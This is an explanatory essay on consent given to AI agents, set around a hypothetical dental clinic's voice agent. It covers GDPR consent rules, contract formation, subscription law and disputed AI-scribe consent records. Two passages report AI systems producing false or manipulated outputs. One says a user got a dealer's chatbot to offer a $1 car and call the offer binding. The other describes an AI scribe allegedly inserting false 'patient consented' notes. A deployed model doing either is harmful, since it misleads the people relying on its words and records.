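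The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), a body of European privacy regulators, explains the conditions for valid consent in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). Most of its examples involve websites, apps and forms, so applying the guidelines to a conversation takes some interpretation.

### Can the patient say no?

Consent is free only if the person can refuse without suffering for it. An agent breaks this rule if it threatens to give away the patient's appointment, or if it asks politely but the clinic treats only patients who accept the training. The EDPB gives the example of a bank that asks customers to let other companies use their payment details for marketing. If customers who refuse would lose their accounts or pay higher fees, their consent isn't free. The same applies to the clinic, because the dentist can treat the patient without Larkfield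 training on the call.

The clinic itself must offer patients an equivalent service without the extra use of their data. It can't reply that an unhappy patient is welcome to find another dentist. The EDPB rejects this argument because it makes her freedom of choice depend on what competitors offer. In an opinion on websites that ask users to consent or pay, the EDPB (2024) cites a Court of Justice ruling that allows "an appropriate fee" for the alternative if necessary. On the phone, the natural alternative is the same call without using it for training. If patients who refuse have to wait twenty minutes for a receptionist, the alternative isn't equivalent.

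Rewarding people for consenting is easier to defend than penalising them for refusing. The EDPB accepts that a fashion retailer may offer personalised discounts to people who share their shopping preferences, since those who later withdraw consent lose only the discounts. By that reasoning, the clinic could take $20 off the filling in return for consent to the training. But if it first raised the price from $240 to $260, it would be charging patients $20 for refusing.

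The EDPB also says that consent isn't free if there is "any element of compulsion, pressure or inability to exercise free will". Read literally, this is stricter than the ethical test for persuasion, because asking again after a refusal would invalidate the consent even if the patient was about to change her mind anyway. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the EDPB describes pressure that *prevents* people from exercising their free will, which is closer to the ethical test. A clinic can avoid this uncertainty by having its agent ask only once.

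Public bodies have more difficulty relying on consent because people often have no realistic alternative to dealing with them. They can still ask for consent when refusing has no negative consequences, as when a public school asks to print pupils' photographs in its magazine. A public dental service could probably ask to use patients' data for training on the same condition.

### One yes for several purposes

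Suppose the agent asks, "May we record this call for quality and improvement?" "Quality and improvement" could mean checking the staff's manners, settling disputes about the price, correcting the agent's mistakes or training Larkfield's models. Her yes doesn't show which of these uses she accepts, and she has no way to accept some and refuse others.

The GDPR requires consent to be specific. The EDPB says that a purpose such as "improving users' experience" is usually too vague, and it repeats the point in its summary *Consent under GDPR* (2026). It also objects to bundling, which means asking for one yes to several purposes. If a retailer asks customers to accept both marketing emails and the sharing of their details with other companies in its group, a single yes is not valid consent to either. The EDPB considers such consent neither freely given nor specific.

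Even a specific yes doesn't cover purposes added later. The EDPB describes a cable company whose subscribers let it use data on their viewing habits to suggest films. If the company later wants to let others use the same data for targeted advertising, it has to ask again. Likewise, if the dental patient agrees in March to a recording that documents her booking, Larkfield can't decide in June to train on it without asking her again.

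The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021) come closer to the clinic's situation. They cover software such as the assistants in smart speakers. In one example, a bank's customers manage their accounts by talking to an assistant that another company designed. If the designer, otherwise a processor, uses the customers' data to improve its own voice recognition, it becomes a controller for that use. Larkfield would also be a controller if it trained on the clinic's calls.

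The EDPB also recommends a separate choice about human review. In an example from its guidelines, a user repeats a command three times because the assistant doesn't understand it, and reviewers then correct the transcripts and add them to the training data. A patient told that software will "learn from" her call may not realise that a stranger might hear her describe her toothache.

### What she must hear before she answers

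The EDPB thinks consent is informed only if the person knows at least who the controller is, what each use of her data is for, what kind of data it involves, and that she can withdraw consent. She must also know about certain automated decisions and risky transfers abroad, if there are any.

A consent request under the GDPR has to name every controller that will rely on the consent, but it doesn't have to name processors. If Larkfield only runs the calls, the agent could leave Larkfield's name out, provided that the clinic mentions its suppliers elsewhere. If Larkfield wants to train on the calls, the agent would have to name it rather than refer to "our technology partners".

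The agent can give this information aloud. The EDPB says in its guidelines on voice assistants that spoken information should be concise and clear, and that people should be able to hear it again. An AI agent has an advantage over a recorded notice because the patient can interrupt and ask who Larkfield is.

The patient also has to know what happens if she refuses. *Orange Romania* (2020) was a case about a phone company that kept copies of customers' identity documents. The Court of Justice ruled that a company must not mislead customers about whether they can still have the contract if they refuse the data use, as CMS's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of "informed consent"* explains. A clinic can break this rule without saying anything false. If the agent asks about training halfway through booking the filling, many patients will assume the booking depends on their answer.

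### What counts as a clear yes

In *Planet49*, a German company ran an online lottery whose sign-up page had a pre-ticked box agreeing to advertising cookies. The Court of Justice held in 2019 that this wasn't consent. The Court thought it impossible to tell whether someone who left the box ticked had agreed or had never noticed it (HSF Kramer, 2019). The judgment also requires websites to tell users how long cookies will operate and whether third parties can access them (CJEU, 2019).

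The spoken equivalent of a pre-ticked box is "We'll use this call to improve our software unless you'd rather we didn't." A patient who replies "My tooth hurts" hasn't opted out, but that doesn't count as consent. The EDPB also says that continuing to use a service isn't consent. Under the GDPR, staying on the line after a recording notice isn't enough, though American courts often accept it as consent to recording.

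In *Orange Romania*, a phone company's sales staff had ticked the consent box themselves. The company said customers had first agreed aloud. The Court held that a tick the company had made couldn't by itself show that the customer had consented. By the same reasoning, if Larkfield's software writes "consent: yes" in its log about a patient, that entry alone doesn't show that the patient consented.

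A call about a filling contains health data, which the GDPR generally bans organisations from using. Larkfield would need an exception, and the realistic one is the patient's explicit consent, which means she has to expressly state that she consents. The EDPB accepts that she can do this by phone if the information is fair, intelligible and clear and the caller asks for a specific confirmation, such as a spoken answer or a key press.

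In one of the EDPB's examples, a hospital phones patients to ask whether it may use their dental records in a research project, and records their spoken agreement. The EDPB treats this as a workable way to get explicit consent. But these patients had already volunteered for a list of people the hospital could approach, so they had a better idea of what the call was about than someone phoning to book a filling would.

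### When the clinic shouldn't ask for consent

Consent is one of six legal bases for using personal data under the GDPR. The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, tells organisations that they often won't need it. Consent is the wrong basis for most of what the clinic does with a patient's data.

| Use of the patient's data | Likely basis | Should the agent ask for consent? |
|---|---|---|
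| Booking the filling and taking payment | Contract with the patient | No |
| Keeping treatment records | Legal duty, where national law imposes one | No |
| Training Larkfield's models on the call | Explicit consent | Yes |
| Recognising the patient by her voice | Explicit consent | Yes, and offer another way to identify her |

The clinic can't avoid the question about training by putting training in the contract. The EDPB says improving a service is generally not necessary for performing a contract, because a voice assistant already works when the customer starts using it.

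Asking for consent that the clinic doesn't need can mislead the patient. Suppose the agent asks, "May we keep your dental records?", the patient says no, and the clinic keeps them because the law requires it to. The agent has offered her a choice she never had. The EDPB calls it "fundamentally unfair" for an organisation to tell people it is relying on their consent when it is relying on another legal basis. The agent should instead tell her that the clinic has to keep the records.

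If the clinic chooses to rely on consent and a patient refuses, or her yes turns out to be invalid, it can't then claim that it had a "legitimate interest" in the training all along. Legitimate interest lets an organisation use data without asking if its reasons outweigh the effect on the person. By asking for consent, an organisation may therefore lose an argument it could have used if it had never asked. That is awkward, but letting companies ignore a refusal would be worse, because the person's answer would then make no difference.

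Clarip's *Consent Required by Danish DPA for Customer Service Call Recording under GDPR* describes a 2019 decision in which Denmark's data protection authority held that telling callers they were being recorded for training purposes didn't make the recording lawful. The authority also rejected the company's claim that it had a legitimate interest in improving its customer service. The case didn't involve an AI, but the notice was much like the one many AI agents now read out.

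In April 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million under the GDPR. It found that in February 2023 Luka had not identified a legal basis for the different things it did with users' data, and that its privacy notice was inadequate. Luka also had no system for checking users' ages, although it said children couldn't use the app. The authority opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained its model. Users' choice to confide in Replika didn't determine what Luka could do with their conversations.

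### Is the EU about to change the rules?

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR and related laws. One of the GDPR changes would state that companies may use personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. None of the GDPR changes had become law by late 2026.

Member states opposed such a rule in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. On 21 October they accepted a version of it in their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks on a final text can start once the European Parliament has its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The camps in Parliament were still far apart in early October, according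 to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026). In *Daten-Omnibus*, Cornelißen (2026) expects Parliament to decide in February 2027.

Critics think the change would severely weaken the GDPR. The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls it "digital expropriation" and argues that companies' interests would automatically outweigh people's rights. On Cornelißen's reading, companies would still have to weigh their interests against the person's, and people could still object. Many AI developers already rely on legitimate interest, so the rule would partly confirm a practice whose legality is disputed.

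The new rule would mainly reduce how often companies have to ask for consent, and it would not make flawed consent valid. It might not help Larkfield at all, because the Council's text allows health data in training sets only if it ends up there incidentally. A company that finds such data must delete it or, if that is impossible, keep it from appearing in the model's outputs or reaching others. A vendor that collects calls from dental clinics would struggle to argue that it obtained health data incidentally.

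The Council's text also has a cookie rule that would suit AI agents well. After a refusal, a website couldn't ask again for the same purpose for at least four months.

### California and Illinois

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but California's Consumer Privacy Act defines consent in almost the same words. It adds that accepting broad terms of use isn't consent, and neither is agreement obtained through dark patterns. The state's regulations give the example of a choice between "Yes" and "Ask me later", which leaves people no way to refuse. An agent that hears "no" and replies "No problem, I'll check with you next time" offers much the same choice.

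Under these regulations, a design can be a dark pattern because of its effect, even if the business didn't intend that effect. The regulations also limit bundling, so an app that uses people's location to find cheap petrol nearby can't make them accept the sale of that location to data brokers as part of the same choice.

However, the California law requires consent much less often than the GDPR does. Businesses can generally collect data without asking, but they need consent for uses people wouldn't reasonably expect. The law also exempts most small businesses and much medical information, so it may not apply to the dental clinic. Larkfield could be large enough to be covered.

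Illinois has a stricter rule for voiceprints. A voiceprint is roughly a numerical profile of someone's voice, so an ordinary recording isn't one. Before collecting a voiceprint, a company must explain in writing why it is collecting it and how long it will keep it, and must get the person's written permission, under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act.

A lawsuit against Zoom shows how an AI tool might break this rule. Two people sued the company in a California federal court on 25 September 2026 over AI Companion, which transcribes and summarises meetings. According to *Zoom class action claims AI Companion collects voiceprints without consent* (Richards, 2026), they allege that the tool tells speakers apart by comparing voice profiles, and that Zoom left meeting hosts to deal with consent. Guests without accounts allegedly saw only the message "AI Companion has been turned on,"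 which didn't ask for their consent.

Zoom could argue that separating one speaker from another doesn't identify anybody. The plaintiffs tried to answer this with an experiment. They say they gave Scribe, a Zoom tool for developers, a meeting recording and unlabelled voice samples recorded separately, and that Scribe matched each sample to the right speaker. If their account is accurate, this is good evidence about Scribe but weaker evidence about AI Companion, because it depends on Zoom's reported statement that the two run on the same technology. The plaintiffs want up to $5,000 per violation.

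Voice agents sometimes mistake a television for the caller. To prevent this, Larkfield might create a voiceprint, a profile of the caller's voice, so that its agent can ignore other sounds. In Illinois, a spoken yes may not be enough to permit this. Since 2024 the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act has accepted electronic signatures, which can include a sound, so a recorded "I agree" might count as one. But the explanation still has to be in writing, so the agent would have to text it to the caller first. The Act excludes information captured from a patient in a health care setting, though it isn't clear that this covers someone talking to software at home.

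### People don't read privacy notices anyway

Hardly anyone reads the written notices that a conversation with an AI agent would replace, so these requirements may seem demanding. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and nearly all missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to give up their first-born child as payment. The EDPB also worries that people who face too many consent requests stop reading them. But these problems do not guarantee that an AI agent would improve matters.

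An agent may well improve understanding, as the chatbot Rumi seems to have done. But unlike an unread notice, an agent can also lead people to disclose more than they need to, as they tended to do with chatbots in several experiments on eliciting personal information.

*Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026) tested whether people protect their personal information better if they can edit a chatbot transcript before sharing it. A chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews, a sensitive subject because some people consider it cheating. One group's answers went straight to the researchers. A second group could edit the transcript first, and a third could edit it with an AI that highlighted identifying details and suggested vaguer replacements. The AI's suggestions significantly reduced the personal information people shared, without making their answers less useful.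 People who edited without help sometimes revealed more, because they added new details. Yet all three groups felt about equally in control, so a patient's feeling of control is poor evidence that she has protected herself.

The clinic's request has the same problem. By the time the agent asks about training, the patient may have mentioned her medication, her divorce and her daughter's school run. If she agreed, Larkfield would receive far more than she would have written on a form. The clinic could reduce the risk by sending her the transcript and letting her remove details before Larkfield receives anything, but Larkfield would then have to cut the same passages from the audio.

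The clinic can also test whether patients understand its explanation. The EDPB describes a company that tests its consent wording on customer panels and revises it until they understand. The clinic could run test calls with patients, then ask them who would get the recording and why. If most of them wrongly answer "the receptionist's manager", the clinic needs a better script.

### The dental clinic's second request

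The agent should finish booking the filling before it mentions training, so that the patient knows her appointment is safe. If she has refused to be recorded, it shouldn't raise the subject at all. Otherwise it could say:

"Your appointment is booked. I have one separate question. Larkfield Voice, the company that runs me, would like to keep this recording for a year and use it to train software that it sells to other businesses. The recording includes what you told me about your teeth, and Larkfield's staff may listen to it. If you say no, your appointment and the price will stay the same. If you say yes, you can change your mind later by ringing this number. Do you agree to Larkfield using the recording in this way?"

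This takes about half a minute to say. It names the company that will use the recording, keeps training separate from everything else and tells her she can refuse. Every sentence has to be true, so Larkfield must delete the recording after a year and the clinic must treat patients who refuse the same as those who agree.

A plain "Yes, I agree" would be explicit consent if she understood the question. "Mm-hm" wouldn't be, and the agent could fairly ask her to confirm with a yes or no. If she says "I suppose so, if you need it", the agent should tell her that the clinic doesn't need it and record a no unless she then clearly agrees.

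## Is a purchase agreed with an AI agent binding?

A patient who says "I suppose so" hasn't given explicit consent to the training, but the same words might commit her to paying $240 for a filling. Under contract law, her agreement depends mainly on how a reasonable listener would understand her words, and little on what she was thinking. That is a much easier test for an AI agent to meet.

### Why contract law asks for less

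American law students usually learn this from *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954). Over drinks in a Virginia restaurant, A. H. Zehmer wrote on the back of a bill that he and his wife would sell W. O. Lucy their farm for $50,000, and both of them signed. Zehmer later said it had been a joke, but the state's highest court enforced the sale because Lucy had reasonably taken him seriously.

The main reason for the rule is that people act on agreements and can't read each other's minds. When the patient books Tuesday at ten, the clinic turns other patients away from that slot. If she could undo the booking by proving she hadn't been listening, the clinic could never rely on a booking. This reason is weaker if software charges her card within seconds and she rings back five minutes later, before the clinic has turned anyone away. But an agreement usually takes effect as soon as someone accepts it, so to get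 out of the booking she would need the clinic's goodwill or one of the rules about mistakes.

Courts apply much the same test online. In *Oberstein v. Live Nation* (2023), a dispute about Ticketmaster's terms of use, the Ninth Circuit asked whether ticket buyers had actual or constructive notice of the terms and had shown that they agreed. Constructive notice means that a reasonable person would have noticed the terms, so a contract can include terms that the buyer never noticed. In Faden and Beauchamp's language, the contract needs only effective consent.

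A contract for a filling may require the patient to pay, but it doesn't give the dentist permission to drill. The patient can still refuse treatment once she is in the chair, and the most the clinic can then claim is money.

### Programs that make contracts

American statutes use the term "electronic agent" for programs like the dental agent. The federal E-SIGN Act defines an electronic agent as a program that starts an action or responds to electronic records without a person reviewing what it does at the time. Under the Act, a court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

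State law is more detailed. The Uniform Law Commission drafted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) as a model for the states, and every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, as enacted in Minnesota Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, two programs can make a contract even if no human knows about it. A person can also make a contract with a program, for example by doing something she is free to refuse to do and "knows or has reason to know" will make the program complete the deal.

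The last condition gives the patient some protection, because if she says "great" while the agent is talking about Tuesday, she may have no reason to know that the word will trigger a payment. But the condition describes only one way of making a contract, so the clinic could still argue that it and the patient made one another way.

A patient who believes Emma is human might also object that she didn't know she was setting off a program. The objection probably fails if she knew she was buying a filling, because the receptionist's identity rarely matters to a sale.

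These statutes answer the objection that no person was on the other side of the transaction. They don't make doubtful consent valid, since the E-SIGN Act leaves other legal duties in place and section 14 leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary law.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It covers international contracts that companies make or carry out with AI (UN Information Service, 2024). It is a template, so it has no force until a country enacts it. It expressly includes systems that operate in a "non-deterministic manner", as a language model does when it gives different answers to the same question.

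### When a seller needs "express informed consent"

Consumer law sometimes requires more than outward agreement. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA) covers internet sales with a "negative option", where the seller treats a customer's silence as acceptance. A free trial that turns into a paid subscription is the usual example. The seller must disclose the important terms before taking billing details, get the customer's express informed consent before charging her, and give her a simple way to stop the charges.

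The Telemarketing Sales Rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), applies to sales by phone and isn't limited to subscriptions. It prohibits submitting a customer's billing details for payment without her express informed consent. If the seller already has her card number, it must make clear which account it will charge and get her express agreement. The rule covers campaigns that involve more than one interstate call, so a clinic that calls only patients in its own state probably isn't covered.

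### How Amazon signed people up for Prime

The best-known case under ROSCA concerned web pages. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) alleged that Amazon had "knowingly duped millions of consumers" into joining Prime, its paid membership.

Many shoppers saw Amazon's offer of Prime during checkout. One version of the page had an orange button labeled "Get FREE Same-Day Delivery". Clicking it enrolled the shopper in Prime, even if she then abandoned her purchase. Amazon charged the card it had on file, either immediately or after a free trial. The only way to continue without enrolling was a link labeled "No thanks, I do not want FREE delivery." The final checkout page described Prime as "FREE" four times.

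Cancelling took longer than signing up. Members who used the online process, which Amazon called "Iliad", had to confirm their decision on three pages. The first page had a button labelled "Cancel My Benefits", which only led to the next page.

Judge John Chun of the federal court in Seattle refused Amazon's request to dismiss the case (*Order Denying Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, 2024). He reasoned that a shopper could take both options to be about delivery speed, or think the orange button was the only way to finish checking out. The price and renewal terms were on the page, but in small print at the bottom, where a reasonable shopper could miss them.

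Amazon later argued that ROSCA didn't apply, because customers accept Prime once, by clicking, and then pay what they agreed to. Chun rejected this in a second *Order* (2025). Members can cancel at any time, so he treated each renewal as a separate contract that the member accepts by staying silent. He then ruled on each of the Act's requirements.

| What ROSCA requires | Ruling of 17 September 2025 |
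|---|---|
| Clear disclosure of the important terms | A question for the jury |
| Disclosure before taking billing details | Amazon broke this rule |
| Express informed consent before charging | A question for the jury |
| A simple way to stop the charges | A question for the jury |

Amazon said it disclosed the terms before getting permission to *use* a customer's card for Prime. But the Act requires disclosure before the seller obtains the card details, and Amazon collected them one page before it disclosed the terms.

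The evidence on consent conflicted. An internal Amazon document said "customers sign up without knowing they did", but several employees testified that few people joined by accident. Amazon also had evidence that shoppers understand what an orange button beside a "No Thanks" link will do.

The trial began on 22 September and the parties settled on its fourth day, before the jury reached a verdict, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion for customers. It admitted none of the disputed allegations, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company and its executives "have always followed the law".

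The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025) requires a clear way to decline Prime, sign-up wording that mentions Prime, and cancellation through the same medium the customer used to join. It also requires automatic refunds of up to $51 for customers who joined through the disputed pages and used no more than three Prime benefits in any twelve-month period.

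Low use is a sensible but rough sign that someone never meant to join. Relying on it includes people who joined knowingly and forgot, and leaves out people who joined by accident but then used free delivery often. The FTC described the refunds as "full relief" for an estimated 35 million people, but a $51 refund covers less than four months of Prime at $14.99 a month.

### An agent that sells a subscription

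Suppose the dental agent also sells a care plan that is free for a month and then costs $15 a month. Halfway through the booking, it asks, "Shall I add your free month of cleaning cover?" A patient who says "sure" has accepted the free month but hasn't expressly agreed to pay $15 a month afterwards, and she may think the cover comes with the filling.

By Chun's reasoning, the surrounding conversation matters as much as the words of the disclosure. He compared the size, colour and position of text on a page. On a call, the equivalents are when the agent mentions the price, how quickly it says it, and what it talks about next. If an agent says "free" four times and "$15" once, just before asking about the customer's toothache, the price is as easy to miss as it would be in small print.

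The clinic already has the customer's card number, which creates another problem. Chun noted in 2024 that a seller may offer to fill in details it already has, but only after making the disclosures. The agent should therefore explain the plan before asking which card to use. If it sells the plan in an online chat, ROSCA also requires the disclosure to be in text. For a free trial sold by phone and charged to a card already on file, the Telemarketing Sales Rule requires the seller to get the card's last four digits from the customer and record the whole call.

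An agent will be harder to judge than a web page. The FTC could attach screenshots of Amazon's pages to its complaint, but an agent may describe the plan differently to each patient. One good script is therefore weak evidence of what any particular patient heard.

### Who answers for the agent's mistakes

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website. The chatbot told him that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket. He bought two flights and applied in time, but the airline refused because its policy excluded applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had included a link to a page with this policy.

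In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

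Moffatt won because the airline had been careless about the accuracy of its information. The tribunal didn't decide that the chatbot had made a contract at the lower fare, and its decision doesn't bind other courts. Still, its reasoning would make it hard for a dental clinic to blame Emma for wrongly telling a patient that her insurance covers the filling.

If a clinic's AI agent quotes a patient $204 instead of $240 and she accepts, the clinic will probably have to honour the lower price, because nothing about it should make her suspicious. If the agent quotes $2.40, she ought to realise that something has gone wrong, and courts generally don't let people take advantage of a mistake they knew about. In December 2023, a man persuaded a California car dealer's chatbot to "sell" him a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1 and to call the offer legally binding, but he could hardly have believed that the dealer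 meant it.

### Do people feel bound by a promise to an AI?

The law may treat agreeing to a purchase with an AI agent like agreeing to one with a receptionist, but people don't necessarily feel the same about the two. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a Chinese consumer lender that used both humans and AI to phone borrowers who had missed a payment and try to get them to promise to pay.

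In a randomised experiment, AI called half of the overdue borrowers until the fifth day after the due date, and humans took over on the sixth. Humans called the other half throughout. By day five, the AI group had repaid 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount, after an adjustment for late payment. The gap shrank to 0.8 points by day 30 but was still 0.7 points a year later. Borrowers whom AI had called first were also 1 to 2 points more likely to miss each of their next twelve payments.

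The researchers also compared debts just below and just above 300 yuan (about $42). The lender left the smaller debts with AI but had humans take over the larger ones by day six. The AI's shortfall reached about 9 points after a month and was still about 5 points after a year.

Promises seem to explain part of this. Borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise payment to the AI than to a human on the first call they answered. Those who did promise the AI were 20 points less likely to pay by the end of the day than those who promised a human, although the human callers also counted promises to pay the next day.

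A research assistant read 100 calls that the AI had labelled as promises and found a promise in only 84. Errors at that rate would account for only about three of the 20 points. It matters more that borrowers chose whether to promise, because the people who promised an AI may have differed from those who promised a human. Humans also called more often and had longer conversations. The AI followed a script in an obviously synthetic voice, and the calls date mainly from 2021 and 2022, so a modern agent might do better.

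These borrowers already owed the money, so their promises added little to their legal duties. But if people also take a purchase less seriously when they agree to it with an AI, contract law will bind them to more than they thought they were agreeing to. The patient will still be bound even if she privately felt that "it's only a machine". The clinic can prevent the misunderstanding by having the agent tell her that saying yes commits her to paying.

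### Misheard words and accidental orders

Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets people undo some mistakes they make while dealing with a program. If the patient orders two whitening kits when she means to order one, she can undo the order, provided the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must also tell the clinic promptly once she notices, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the kits, and have received no benefit from them. If the agent reads the order back and waits for an answer, the patient can catch the error, and the clinic is less likely to have the order undone later.

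That rule covers the patient's errors. If she authorises a deposit of $14 and the speech recogniser records $40, the error is the agent's, and she can rely on ordinary contract law. A reasonable listener would have heard $14, so she hasn't agreed to $40.

An AI agent may hear a "yes" that the customer didn't say. In January 2017, a San Diego television presenter repeated a child's request to Amazon's voice assistant for a dollhouse, and viewers complained that their own devices had tried to order one. If the dental agent mistakes a "yes" from the patient's television for her answer, she hasn't agreed to anything, even if the recording is clear.

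People who change their minds have fewer rights. The FTC's three-day cooling-off rule covers sales such as those made at the customer's door, but not sales made entirely by phone. In the European Union, consumers usually have fourteen days to withdraw from a purchase made by phone or online, and member states can make phone purchases binding only once the customer confirms in writing. Neither rule would help with the filling, because the EU directive excludes health care.

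### The same filling, booked two ways

Suppose the agent tells a patient that it is an AI calling for Park Street Dental and that a filling on Tuesday at ten costs $240. It says that if she says yes, it will charge the card ending in 4417 today, and that she can cancel for a full refund until Monday at ten. She says, "Yes, go ahead." The agent repeats the date and the price and gives her time to correct them.

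This booking binds her, even if she was unloading the dishwasher and took in only the word "Tuesday". She heard the terms and agreed aloud, and the clinic had no reason to think she wasn't listening. If she misses the Monday deadline, the clinic can rely on its cancellation terms, provided local law allows them.

Now suppose she describes her toothache and the agent replies, "We can see you on Tuesday at ten. I'll use the details we have on file, all right?" She says, "Oh, that's wonderful, thank you," and the agent charges her $240.

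This patient sounds much keener than the first, but she has agreed only to an appointment. The agent didn't mention a price, and "details" could mean her address. She had no reason to know that thanking Emma would complete a payment, so the clinic should refund it. If she has the filling on Tuesday, she will still owe something, because courts usually expect people who accept a service to pay a reasonable price for it.

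## How is consent given to an AI agent proved and withdrawn?

If the dental patient disputes the $240 charge, the clinic will rely on the call log that the agent wrote. Such records can be false. In July 2025, Jose Saucedo had a routine physical at a Sharp HealthCare clinic in San Diego. He later read in his patient portal notes that the clinic had advised him of an audio recording and that he had consented. In *Saucedo v. Sharp HealthCare*, filed in San Diego Superior Court that November, he alleges that nobody had told him about a recording or asked for his consent.

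The clinic used Abridge, the AI scribe, to record the visit and draft the notes. According to De Marco's *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*, the claim is that Abridge inserted the statements automatically. Medscape Medical News' *Sharp HealthCare Sued Over AI Scribe, Patient Consent* quotes the complaint's allegation that the defendants "used boilerplate language" although they knew they had no reliable procedure for getting consent. Both accounts could be true, because software can insert a stock sentence. If it did, the same words could appear in the notes of other patients whom nobody asked for consent. By the lawsuit's estimate, Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients.

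According to the complaint, the clinic apologised to Saucedo and acknowledged the recording. It told him Abridge kept recordings for 30 days and couldn't delete his sooner, and it offered to remove or change the note. Sisson's *Does AI belong in the exam room?* reports that Sharp has publicly said patient safety and privacy are its top priorities and that it can't comment on pending litigation. The case was still open when EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* covered a similar suit patients brought against Sutter Health in April 2026.

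Doctors who use Abridge must review each draft before it enters a patient's official record. If Saucedo is right, this review failed to catch an error about something his doctor knew first-hand. Brady (2026), in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, warns that these tools' mistakes can be hard to detect, and a stock sentence is especially easy to skim past. Saucedo wants his records amended, according to *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* in Becker's Hospital Review. A clinic that corrects such a note should also keep the original, because it is evidence of what went wrong.

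### How a consent record can be false

When the dental agent asks for consent, judges the answer and writes the note, nobody else from the clinic has heard the call. A doctor also does all three, but can remember the conversation and answer questions about it in court.

The agent's mistakes also spread from one record to the next. If the speech recogniser turns "I do mind" into "I don't mind", the transcript, the log entry and the confirmation message will all match. All three depend on the same misheard word, so the match between them is not extra evidence that the patient agreed.

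| What goes wrong | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent mishears the answer | "I do mind" becomes "I don't mind" | The audio |
| A template supplies the answer | Every log entry includes "patient consented" | A log entry with that sentence from a call that ended before the question |
| A summary invents agreement | The patient asks how long Larkfield keeps recordings, and the summary reads "agreed to training" | The transcript |
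| The log names the wrong person | The patient's husband answers her phone and says yes | A question about who is speaking |

### Who has to prove it

Under Article 7(1) of the GDPR, an organisation that relies on consent must be able to demonstrate that the person consented. If the evidence is missing or ambiguous, the organisation fails to meet this requirement.

A signature may not be enough to prove consent. In *Orange Romania*, customers had signed contracts in which the phone company's staff had already ticked the consent box. The Court of Justice held that these signatures didn't show that the customers had read and accepted the clause about copying their identity documents. The court also objected that customers who refused had to complete an extra form. An agent would create a similar obstacle if it asked for a reason only when someone said no.

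In the United States, who has to prove consent depends on the law involved. Courts generally expect a company that makes robocalls to prove that it had the required prior express consent. But California's standard jury instructions for recording confidential conversations require the person suing to prove that the defendant didn't have everyone's consent. A patient in Saucedo's position may therefore have to prove that he didn't consent, despite a note in his medical record that he did.

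Patients may also be unable to get the best evidence. Henry's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* describes *Raphael v. Mantei*, in which a patient in Washington state asked for an AI scribe's recording of her video appointment. In August 2026, a trial judge ruled that she had no right to the recording under the state's medical records law, because the clinic used it for an "administrative purpose", to help write the notes. Medical associations had argued that such recordings are like dictation and contain none of the doctor's professional judgement.

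That argument is reasonable for a diagnosis, where the finished note reflects what the doctor concluded. It is much weaker for consent, because whether a patient agreed depends on what she said, and the recording is better evidence of that than the note. The ruling concerned one state's records law, not what a court can order a clinic to produce in a lawsuit. Federal health privacy law gives patients a right to see and correct certain records, and Thompson Coburn's *Compliance Considerations and Practical Guidance for Deploying AI Scribes in Healthcare* advises clinics to make clear whether those records include audio and draft transcripts.

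Deleting a recording quickly protects the patient's privacy but can also destroy her evidence. Saucedo asked Sharp and Abridge to delete his recording, but if it captured the whole visit, it might have been the best proof that nobody asked for his consent.

### Bringing in someone independent

American phone companies had a similar problem with "slamming", in which a company switched customers to its own service without their permission. The FCC's rule against it, 47 CFR 64.1120, gives companies several ways to confirm an order, such as having an independent person or system check it with the customer by phone.

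The verifier must work in a separate location, free of the phone company's control, and must have no financial incentive to confirm orders. The salesperson may connect the call but has to leave it once the verifier is on the line. The verifier then has to establish:

- the date, who the customer is, and that she has authority to make the change;
- that she wants to change company, and understands that this isn't just an upgrade or a combined bill;
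- which company she is switching to, and which phone numbers and services will move.

The verifier must use the language of the sales call and record the whole verification. The phone company must keep the recording for at least two years. An automated system may do the verification on the same terms, provided the customer can ask for a live person at any time.

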